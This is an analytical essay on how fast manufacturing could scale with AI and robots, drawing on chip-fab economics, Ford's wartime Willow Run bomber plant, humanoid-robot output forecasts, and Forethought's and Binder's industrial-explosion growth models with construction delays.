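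Better forecasts and guarantees could each change such a decision. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion and will earn $16 billion over its life if demand stays high, but $4 billion if demand collapses. If both are equally likely, expected earnings are $10 billion, which only covers the cost, so the supplier has no reason to build. If a better forecast put the chance of high demand at 80 percent, expected earnings would be $13.6 billion, and building would make sense. If it put the chance at 20 percent, the supplier could avoid a likely loss. If buyers instead guaranteed the supplier earnings of at least $9 billion, it could expect a profit as long as the chance of high demand was above about 14 percent.

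A superhuman forecaster would need honest data. Ulrich, Mester and colleagues (2025), some of whom work with Infineon, propose an industry-wide survey of demand, inventory and cancelled orders. They point out that the organizers of existing surveys can see each company's answers. An AI ordering chips for one buyer would have the same reason to exaggerate as a human purchasing manager, and might do it more convincingly.

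Even a perfect forecast of demand wouldn't prevent every glut. If the market needs two more fabs and four companies each build one, prices will still crash. To avoid this, each company also has to know what its rivals are building, and competition law limits how far they can coordinate.

Guaranteed purchases address several of these problems, and memory makers now insist on them. SK hynix has agreed to contracts with about ten customers, typically for five years, that include purchase commitments and deposits. Such contracts cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity to binding multi-year deals. Deposits also make it expensive for buyers to order chips they don't need, so these orders should be a better guide to true demand.

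Patel and Dean argue that AI companies could afford to go much further. The largest gas-turbine makers expect about $100 billion in turbine revenue over five years and together invest around $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If buyers paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation makes up only about 7 percent of a data centre's cost, so buyers might accept the higher price to get turbines sooner.

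A guarantee to buy chips can get a chipmaker to decide to build sooner, but new capacity can still take three to five years to open, according to the Chicago Fed. To have more of the older chips in 2021, carmakers would have had to make that guarantee by about 2017, when most had no trouble getting those chips.

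## Wartime production and the outlook for robots

For most of the Second World War, the American government wanted more aircraft than manufacturers could build, and it paid for 89 percent of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Even so, a new assembly plant took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Wartime factories therefore give some idea of how long it takes to scale up production when money and demand are almost unlimited, and forecasters have used them to estimate how fast the world could make robots.

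### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford broke ground in April 1941 on a plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, where it planned to build the B-24, a four-engined bomber, on an assembly line like those it used for cars. The government soon enlarged the plan to 200 complete bombers a month, plus 150 kits of parts for other plants to assemble. Ford delivered its first complete bomber in September 1942, 17 months after the groundbreaking, about average for a new aircraft plant.

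The ramp-up went worse. In February 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating war production, announced that there was "virtually no production" at the plant, according to the Evening Post's *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants* (1943). The early figures in the table come from *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, and the average for the rest of 1943 is calculated from the Army's totals.

| Period | Complete B-24s |
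|---|---|
| All of 1942 | 56 |
| January 1943 | 37 |
| February 1943 | 70 |
| March 1943 | 96 |
| April 1943 | 146 |
| May to December 1943 | about 114 a month |
| Best month of 1944 | 428 or 453 |

Ford kept losing workers at Willow Run. Edsel Ford, the company's president, told Truman's committee that more than 10,000 people had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces, according to Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943). The plant then employed about 30,000. It was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, the government was rationing petrol and tyres, and there was little housing nearby. Ford had to train the new workers, many of them as riveters, and each bomber had more than 300,000 rivets.

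The Army also kept changing the design. Before the war, skilled mechanics had built each aircraft largely by hand and adjusted the parts as they went, so they could handle a change fairly easily. Ford had built its line around a fixed design. It used hard steel dies where aircraft makers preferred softer metal, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. The steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, but they were worth the expense only if the design stayed the same long enough. In June 1943 Ford switched to a new version of the bomber with many structural changes, which probably helps explain why output stalled that year. In September the Army's purchasing staff seriously suggested that the government take over the plant's management.

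The Army eventually kept many of the changes off the assembly lines by making them after the aircraft were built. From January 1942 it opened modification centres, where mechanics added guns, armour or radio equipment to finished aircraft. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak, according to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history. Willow Run employed about as many. Ford also moved some of its work to other plants from the spring of 1943 and replaced some riveted parts with castings.

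Production peaked in 1944. The official history gives a peak of 428 complete bombers in August, while The Henry Ford gives 453 in April, built in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. Ford was planning to reach 650 a month when the government cut its order that autumn.

### Factories that nobody could run yet

Willow Run took at least 19 months to go from its first bomber to peak production. The average new assembly plant took 18 months to produce an acceptable aircraft and another 13 to reach full operation.

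Companies could build factories faster than they could learn to run them. In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces, told his staff that four other new bomber plants were working at 20 percent of capacity or less. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes late deliveries to poor management and shortages of labour and materials, since the country had enough factory space by then.

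The five leading airframe makers employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. A study quoted in *The Production Record* concluded that the time companies needed to build up their management was one of the main limits on the expansion.

Superhuman engineering would help most with that shortage, because a company could run copies of its best manager and best engineers in every plant. These copies could also have worked out within hours which of Willow Run's 30,000 or so dies a design change affected. Ford would still have had to recut those dies and, without robots, to recruit, house and train tens of thousands of people. AI instructors might have made the training quicker, but the army would still have drafted trainees.

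### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how fast robot output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For each case in the table, they compared growth before and after a sudden jump in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. FPV drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera.

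| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

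Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases the shock raised the multiplier by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Rubber is well above that range because the United States started with almost no synthetic rubber industry and took four years to build one. Drones are below it, but the figure is global and presumably understates growth in Ukraine, which was much faster and began in small workshops.

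Denain and Rivière then apply the same range to robots. Output of quadrupeds, the four-legged robots that companies use for inspection and security, has been doubling every 10 months, or growing about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling time of five to seven months. Their own estimate is five to eight months. For mature products such as industrial arms and drones, they estimate 10 to 16 months.

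The method is less reliable for humanoids, because the industry is tiny and most of its customers buy for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to a doubling every nine months and that output reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock arrives. Three years of wartime acceleration would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year. To reach 30 million, output would have to multiply by 5.3 every year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases.

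### Floor space and reducers

The estimate is lower once factories and parts are included. Even in China, the first new factories would take at least six to nine months to open, and most Western ones would take more than two years.

Factory space is a smaller problem than it might seem. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Between January 1940 and December 1943, American makers of aircraft, engines and propellers expanded their factory space from 13 million square feet to 175 million, adding more than the humanoid plants would need.

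Converting car plants may be slower than Denain and Rivière suggest. Their figure of six to ten months comes from carmakers that switched from one car model to another. During the war, converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about 23 months, as long as building a new engine plant, because toolmakers needed that long to make the special machinery. A robot maker could avoid much of this delay by designing the robot around machines that car plants already have.

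The supply of precision reducers for the joints is still the tightest limit on parts. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six planetary reducers, in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids.

Halving the number of planetary reducers in each robot would not raise the production limit, because cycloidal reducers would still run out at 500,000 robots. Halving both would raise the limit to a million, at which point strain wave gears, the compact type used in wrists and fingers, would run short. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, would run short at 1.25 million. Parts such as cameras, bearings and batteries are so plentiful that humanoids would hardly affect the supply.

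More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software can sometimes make up for simpler hands.

Reducers are also much easier to make than advanced chips, because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a shock. With a shock, they think it could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

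### The 2030 estimates as a baseline

The next table gives Denain and Rivière's estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030 if the shock comes at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Achievable | Middle estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
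| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Some of the high-end figures are more likely than others. Denain and Rivière consider 20 million quadrupeds plausible, though close to the most that reducer makers could support. More than 15 million humanoids would require things to go unusually well, and a billion drones looks hard because propeller makers would have to expand so much in three years.

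The achievable range for humanoids is a cautious estimate. Even without any acceleration, output would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every nine months from 200,000 a year.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Their estimates are therefore a baseline that doesn't include any time superhuman engineering might save.

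The time saved would depend on what the AI sped up. Suppose humanoid output follows its trend through 2028 and reaches 500,000 a year, while companies build new factories. To reach 5 to 10 million a year two years later, output would have to multiply by 3.2 to 4.5 each year. If AI did no more than open the first new factories six months sooner, output at the end of 2030 would be only about 12 to 33 percent higher, because output would have been growing during those six months anyway.

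Faster growth afterwards would matter more. If AI cut the doubling time by a quarter in 2029 and 2030, output would reach about 11 million instead of 5 million, or 27 million instead of 10 million. AI would have to speed up every later wave of factories and the reducer plants that supply them. Both of the higher totals are also near or above the most that Denain and Rivière think reducers could support, so AI would probably have to redesign the robots too.

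### How far wartime resembles a robot boom

Wartime governments had powers that robot makers lack. The United States halted production of cars and light trucks after January 1942, and by June about 66 percent of the car industry's machine tools were being used for war work. Car companies had earlier insisted that they could convert only 10 to 15 percent. A robot maker would have to persuade the owners of such plants to convert them or pay more than competing users of the plants, although high enough profits might have much the same effect as a government order.

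The American expansion also had an early start. Britain and France began ordering American aircraft in 1938, and by February 1941 their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. The Army Air Forces in World War II estimates that their money brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year. A robot boom that surprised everyone would begin without factories built in advance, so its first year or two could be slower than wartime growth rates suggest.

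Demand for capable robots, however, could be larger than any of these shocks. Armies need a limited number of tanks, but billions of people do physical work, and a robot that did it for a fraction of the cost would have an enormous market. Demand would also last longer. Wartime production collapsed as soon as the fighting ended, and companies that expect such a collapse are reluctant to build plants with their own money.

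Still, Willow Run had nearly all the orders and money it could use, and its managers took a year and a half to get the line to full speed. Greater demand would probably lead companies to start more factories at once without making each one ramp up much faster. It would also worsen the shortage of experienced managers and engineers, which is where AI could make the largest difference.

### Robot production in 2026

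So far humanoid output has grown roughly as Denain and Rivière assumed. Companies installed about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. If output kept doubling every six months, as it had in previous years, it would reach 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects just over 50,000.

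Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). At that growth rate, shipments double about every eight months. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, shipments would need to double about every ten months from the third-quarter rate.

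Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC that imply about 24,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. But *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone. Part of the gap may come from what each organization calls a humanoid. Unitree, one of the largest makers, excludes wheeled robots from its own total of about 18,000, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), while Counterpoint's article discusses a wheeled model among the humanoids.

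The demand shock hasn't started. More than 60 percent of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, a combined total of about 4,000 robots.

Reducer makers therefore face the same decision as the chipmakers who hesitated to build fabs. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, about a third of the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a shock. A supplier that believes this forecast has little reason to expand tenfold. Humanoids will use only about a tenth of the scarcest reducers in 2026, but if they follow the trend Denain and Rivière assume, they will need all of today's output by the end of 2028. Suppliers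 that wait for a shock at the end of 2027 would then have about a year to expand.

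## Estimates of how fast an automated economy could build itself

Denain and Rivière's estimates mostly leave out robots that build robots, but two other estimates start from full automation. In Forethought's 2025 note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a doubling time of about a year from two short calculations. In a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, got a similar figure from detailed data on American industry. When Binder let production methods change, the doubling time fell to four to eight months. The lower figure also depends on how soon new factories start working, a delay that Binder assumed rather than calculated.

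### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought expects nanotechnology to follow the stages of AI-directed human labour and robot factories, with very small machines building most things. This third stage would be the fastest because small things, such as bacteria, can copy themselves more quickly than large ones.

Forethought expects a tenfold gain from AI-directed workers, which it estimates by multiplying three rough factors. Better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. The first two factors come from studies of how far the best workers and firms outperform the average. One commenter objected that Forethought had assumed a normal distribution of workers' productivity, which would understate the gain if a few workers are many times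 better than the rest.

The factor of three for firms looks high. In the third part of the series, Binder estimated how much of the gap between average and excellent factories AI could close by improving things such as management, and found that a typical manufacturer would gain only about a tenth in output per unit of input. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain such a large difference between the estimates. The last factor might be realistic in a rich country, but worldwide there are far fewer office workers than manual workers.

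### Two short calculations

Forethought's preferred method compares the value factories produce each year with the value of the factories themselves. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Both figures appear as billions in the note, an error that doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that output could become new factories, manufacturers would need about two years to duplicate what they have. Forethought thinks better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, more than offsetting construction delays, and estimates a year or less.

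Two years is a little too long an estimate of the doubling time from this ratio, because new factories would start contributing before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment and no delays, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years. But the ratio leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that manufacturers depend on, which would also have to grow.

The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

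Forethought gives two reasons why the number of robots couldn't double that fast. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which might last ten years. If robots doubled every year, their makers would have to pay for whole new factories within that year, which could make this part of the cost ten times as high. Second, the makers would have to build those factories in weeks. These problems lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human office work brings it back to about one year.

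Forethought stated two important assumptions only in replies to comments. The first is that people reinvest everything they produce. At today's rate of about a fifth, growth would be five times slower. The second is that AI is as good as the best humans "but nothing stronger", although the note attributes part of the productivity gain to superhuman AI. The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but the end of the appendix suggests "a few years". Sales of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, so a few years is the safer estimate.

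### Would growth keep accelerating?

Forethought expects doubling times to shrink as robots get cheaper. Costs fall as total production rises, a relationship called an experience curve. In the industries Forethought lists, total production typically has to double between one and ten times to halve the cost. It takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

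Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. The total, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, never exceeds six years. Growth can't become infinite, so something else must limit it before then.

A commenter asked whether a superintelligence would need fewer doublings than people do to halve costs. Forethought replied that the gain would probably come only once. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot, costs would immediately fall to the level people would reach after making ten times as many robots, then follow the same curve. If halving costs takes three doublings, that initial drop would be slightly more than half.

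The commenter answered that a less capable producer may stop improving. Ten-year-olds running a robot factory might never make a robot that worked, however many they built. Modern engineers can build a sound rope bridge on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. Forethought accepted that AI might gain a lasting advantage if it discovered a better way of learning, as people did with the scientific method.

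The two views diverge as production grows. Once output has risen 1,024-fold, costs fall about tenfold on the three-doublings curve, or about 22-fold with the head start. If AI needed only one doubling of output to halve costs, they would fall 1,024-fold.

Both could be right about different kinds of learning. On an experience curve, each halving of cost takes many more units than the one before, so superhuman engineers who learned ten times as much from each unit would get only a one-time drop in the industry's costs. But by Terwiesch and Xu's rule for a single production line, each halving of waste takes about the same effort. Engineers who learned ten times as much from each experiment would therefore get through every halving ten times as fast, and could shorten every ramp-up by a large factor.

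Forethought also extrapolated the curves to about 100 trillion robots, the most that sunlight could power, and got doubling times of days or less. It compared these with fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which take about six weeks. Forethought first called days or weeks an upper limit on speed, but withdrew that claim in the comments because engineers might do better than evolution or might find that a fly-sized machine can't rebuild an economy.

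### Counting every supplier

Binder's method includes the mines and power stations that Forethought's ratio leaves out. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium, and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry uses.

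The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth such an economy can sustain. Suppose an economy has 300 identical machines. One machine can build another in a year, but it needs a tonne of steel, which takes two machines a year to make. The best plan is to have 100 machines build machines and 200 make steel, which gives 100 new machines, or growth of a third. An even split would produce only enough steel for 75. If 30 machines also wear out each year, the best plan adds a net 70, or 23 percent.

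Binder did the same calculation for about 400 American industries, using tables for 2017 and assuming that all output goes into further growth, robots and computers replace every worker, and production methods otherwise stay the same. If factories keep their current hours and labour costs nothing, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.61 a year, doubling about every 14 months. Running factories around the clock, as in wartime, raises the rate to 0.85. Paying for computing and for robots at $30,000 each lowers that to 0.79, a doubling every ten or eleven months.

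In such an economy, machinery would grow from about 1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction from about 5 percent to almost 20 percent.

In a later article, Binder plays down the effect of a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing, but in the original post that rise cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46. Energy matters about as much. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and an economy running on solar panels and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year at the prices expected for 2030.

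Binder thinks a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't prevent the growth. If one task in 20 still needed people, everyone freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works only if people can move to the remaining task quickly.

Even with 400 industries, the tables are probably too coarse to separate scarce precision reducers from ordinary gears, so Binder's growth rate would not reflect a shortage of one small part, like the 2021 car chip shortage.

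### Adding construction delays

*The AI Industrial Explosion* then accounts for the delay before new capital starts to produce. In an economy that doubles every year, steel that sits in an unfinished building for two years could have become four times as much capital elsewhere. The next table gives some of Binder's results for an economy with a growth rate of 0.79 before delays.

| Delay for structures | Delay for equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
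|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 0.1 year | 0.66 | 12.6 |
| 1 year | 3 months | 0.57 | 14.6 |
| 2 years | 6 months | 0.46 | 18.1 |

Even the longest delays add less than eight months to the doubling time. By these figures, slow construction alone wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion.

Each delay in the table is half the construction time, which Binder uses because builders use materials gradually. If a project takes a year, the average beam or pipe waits about six months before the building opens. The six-month row therefore represents a project that takes about a year, roughly what Tesla needed in Shanghai from groundbreaking to the first handover of cars. The 168 days that Binder gives as that plant's building time cover only its grid connection.

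Counting only half the time makes sense during construction but not afterwards, because all of a completed factory's capital is idle until its lines work. In the earlier 42-month example, the 12 months of construction would count as 6, but the 6 months of commissioning would count in full. The 24 months of learning cycles would too if the factory sold almost nothing during them. The total would then be 36 months, compared with 21 if Binder's rule applied to the whole project.

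### Getting there from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already makes mostly machines, metals and buildings. In the second part of the series, Binder calculated how fast the present American economy could become like that without cutting anyone's consumption. Energy production is the slowest important industry to expand, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. It doubles in 2.4 years with no delays, and in about four years with delays of half a year for structures and a tenth of a year for equipment.

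An average delay of less than six months adds more than a year and a half, probably because the delay occurs several times in a row. The economy has to build machine-tool factories before it can equip steel mills, and steel mills before it can build many power stations.

Later doublings are faster because the economy has the right industries by then. If people reinvest half of all output and the average delay is six months, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. If they reinvest 30 percent and the average delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

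In Binder's calculation, the American economy passes 20 million robots after about four years. Binder compared this with Denain and Rivière's estimate that the world could be making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 in favourable conditions. The two are broadly consistent, but Binder assumes an economy that starts with mature robots and an ideal planner who knows what every industry will need. On the other hand, companies may have expanded robot and machinery production considerably before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

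### Changing how things are made

Up to this point, Binder kept the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In the third part of the series, Binder allows other methods, but only those using technology that exists now or existed in the past.

The most certain saving comes from removing what factories need only because people work there, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With Binder's shortest delays, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

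Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because for most of its life it will be a tiny part of the economy. But it is hard to know how much cheaper the equipment could be. Anthropic's model Claude supplied the upper limits on savings for each type of equipment, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support them.

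Older methods also help. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty workers while a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. When robots make labour almost free, the older mill becomes the better choice. Binder compared 97 products across five sets of American tables going back to 1947 and let the economy use the cheapest method for each.

Together, these changes give a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months. The most optimistic combination gives a rate of 1.84, which corresponds to a doubling time of four and a half months.

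### Why delays matter more in a faster economy

Binder explains the effect of delays with a model of an economy that has only one industry. Each dollar of capital produces *a* dollars of new capital a year, and new capital takes τ years to start working. Without the delay, the economy would grow at the rate *a*. With it, the capital that starts work today was the output of a smaller economy τ years ago, smaller by a factor of e^(rτ), where *r* is the actual growth rate. So *r* equals *a* divided by that factor, or:

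**r × e^(rτ) = a**

| Growth without delay | No delay | 6-month delay | 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.8 | 0.80 (10 months to double) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.38 (22 months) |
| *a* = 8 | 8.0 (1 month) | 2.4 (3.5 months) | 1.03 (8 months) |

With a two-year delay, making the economy's machines ten times as productive raises the growth rate less than threefold, from 0.38 to 1.03. Cutting the delay to six months then raises it to 2.4. Both improvements contribute to growth, but the delay matters more as the machines become more productive.

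This weakens Forethought's argument that growth would accelerate because making robots twice as easy to produce doubles the growth rate. With a six-month delay, doubling *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 raises the growth rate by about 65 percent, but doubling *a* from 8 to 16 raises it by only about 34 percent. Even if machines became a thousand times as productive as in the slower economy, output would still take about four weeks to double. To reach the doubling times of hours or days that Forethought extrapolates, people or AI would also have to build and start factories in days.

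If every factory in the slower economy followed the 42-month schedule and produced nothing until the end, output would double about every 27 months according to the equation. The 26-month schedule, which superhuman engineering alone might achieve, would shorten this to about 20 months, and the 16-month schedule would shorten it to about 17.

### Are the shorter delays realistic?

Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes no time for permits or administration, the fastest construction time anyone has demonstrated for each kind of building, and commissioning in heavy industry that is about three times faster. The growth rate follows from these assumptions, so it isn't evidence that AI would achieve these speeds.

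An estimate that removes permit time assumes that governments will approve projects with almost no delay. Shanghai's inspectors approved part of Tesla's factory within three days, so waits can nearly disappear when officials want a project to succeed. But better engineering wouldn't have settled the dispute over safety rules at the Fogbank facility. The inspections at Emergent's vaccine plant found faults, so a government that skipped such inspections might lose more production than it gained.

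The fast construction times have better support. Human crews in China have already built factories in six to nine months, so robots working day and night could plausibly match them. Chip fabs are harder, since even Taiwanese fabs take about 19 months. Tesla's slow project near Berlin also shows that typical projects can fall short of the record. In an automated economy, though, the same AI could manage every site, so typical projects should come closer to it.

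A threefold cut in commissioning time is plausible for a copied factory, given Intel's record with Copy Exactly. The evidence is weaker for a new process, because Opus 5.5 showed its advantage at choosing experiments in AI research rather than in a factory. Binder's economy would contain many new processes, because the same calculation includes cheaper equipment, machines without cabs and updated versions of old steel mills. Engineers would have to debug each of these before copying it.

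Binder's largest omission is probably the time ordinary factories take to ramp up. Binder included commissioning delays for 19 industries, mostly heavy ones such as metals, chemicals and chips, but none for robot-making. Yet Tesla took nine to twelve months to ramp up Model 3 production, and Ford took at least 19 months at Willow Run. If slow ramp-ups had the same effect as a further six months of delay on all new capital, a doubling time of five and a half months would rise to about eight months under the one-industry equation, which is at the slow end of Binder's range.

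Binder also cut most production times to a third, which would reduce the time to make a chip wafer from 90 days to 30. Removing all the waiting might save only 45 days, so the machines would also have to process wafers faster to reach 30. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* disputes how much AI could speed up fabs.

Binder left out the time buyers spend in queues. For a large electrical transformer, Binder counted only the roughly three months it takes to make one, though a buyer may wait years. This is reasonable for a maximum growth rate, since an ideal planner would have built enough transformer factories in advance. But real companies would have to foresee demand that doubles every few months and risk their own money on it, which chipmakers and turbine makers have been reluctant to do at much lower growth rates. Grilo (2026), in a comment on the podcast *How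 Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, concluded that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

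## The argument that factory ramp-up sets a hard floor

Binder's fastest estimates assume that an automated economy can build factories and get them working within months. Some people think this is impossible because scale-up has a hard floor, a minimum time that no amount of intelligence could reduce. Their argument has four premises:

1. Physics or chemistry fixes how long some steps take.
2. These steps are on the critical path, so they delay the whole project.
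3. Engineers can't avoid them by changing the product or the way they make it.
4. The steps add up to years.

If all four are true, scale-up takes years no matter how clever the engineers are. Every product takes some time to scale up, so the disagreement is over whether the minimum is months or years.

### A Samsung engineer's forecast

The most detailed case for a floor is about chips. An engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States estimated the gain if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, and thinks it would be about the same even if capable humanoid robots arrived too.

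| | Yearly growth in output now | With AI | Years to double now | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 7% | 8.4–9.1% | 10.2 | 8.0–8.6 |
| Advanced chips | 14% | 16.8–18.2% | 5.3 | 4.1–4.5 |

The engineer expects AI to do process and equipment engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster, so office work would cause little delay, but the physical steps would remain. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including the work inside the fab. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop with use. Getting good yields from the most advanced processes has taken one to two years of running trial wafers. The engineer doubts that simulation could replace trial wafers, partly because some faults appear only when a fab runs 1,000 wafers a day.

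The engineer thinks robots would add little because machines already do almost everything in an advanced fab except maintenance and repair. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so managers would test it for months before trusting it. Even perfect robots might raise output by less than 1 percent. People can also train for entry-level technician jobs in eight to ten weeks, so a shortage of technicians needn't last.

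The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident about these bottlenecks but admits that the growth figures are a guess from experience rather than a calculation from the durations. The figures cover only the next two or three years, about as long as a fab takes to build. AI that arrived tomorrow could do little in that time except get more out of existing fabs, so a small gain is plausible. The forecast is much weaker evidence about the years after that, when fabs that AI had helped to plan would be opening.

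Several findings would change the engineer's mind:

- AI predicts yields accurately without trial wafers.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Somebody makes concrete that reaches full strength in hours.
- Somebody finds another way to print the finest patterns.
- History turns out to contain a case in which automation removed the need for physical trials in a similarly complex industry.

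Intel's Copy Exactly method comes close to the last of these. It let engineers do most of the trials in one factory instead of repeating them in each new one.

### Waits that engineers can shorten

Physics usually fixes how fast something happens under particular conditions, and engineers can often change the conditions. For example, they can test electronics at high temperatures so that faults develop sooner. For many kinds of fault, the speed-up is roughly:

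**speed-up = e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))**

*T₁* is the normal temperature and *T₂* the test temperature, both in kelvins. *E* measures how strongly heat speeds up the fault, and *k* is a physical constant. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 55 to 125 degrees Celsius makes the fault develop about 78 times as fast, so a test can reproduce a year of use in less than five days.

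Using heat to age parts faster in tests works only for faults that heat speeds up predictably. Too much heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. A superhuman engineer could choose better tests, but would still need some normally aged parts to check the results against.

Builders can often avoid waiting for concrete by putting up a steel frame or using concrete sections that a factory cast and cured weeks earlier. The concrete in those sections still takes a month to reach full strength, but that month no longer delays construction.

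The waits in a chip fab are harder to avoid. A rough minimum for a fab with a proven process might be one month for foundations, six for the building, four to install the EUV machines, three to test the equipment, and three for the first wafers. That is 17 months in total, 14 of them before any wafers start. Six months for the building is optimistic, since it matches the fastest Chinese construction of ordinary factories. Exyte's figure for Taiwan is 19 months, including permits and design. That is not far above 14, so Taiwanese companies may already be close to the minimum. American projects take twice as long as Taiwanese ones.

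Robots could help more with this than the Samsung engineer suggests, because they could build the next fab around the clock even if they add almost nothing to a working one.

### Building many factories at once

A long delay for each fab lowers the growth rate, as the lag equation shows, but companies can still start many fabs at once. The supply of machines, mainly ASML's for advanced chips, limits how many.

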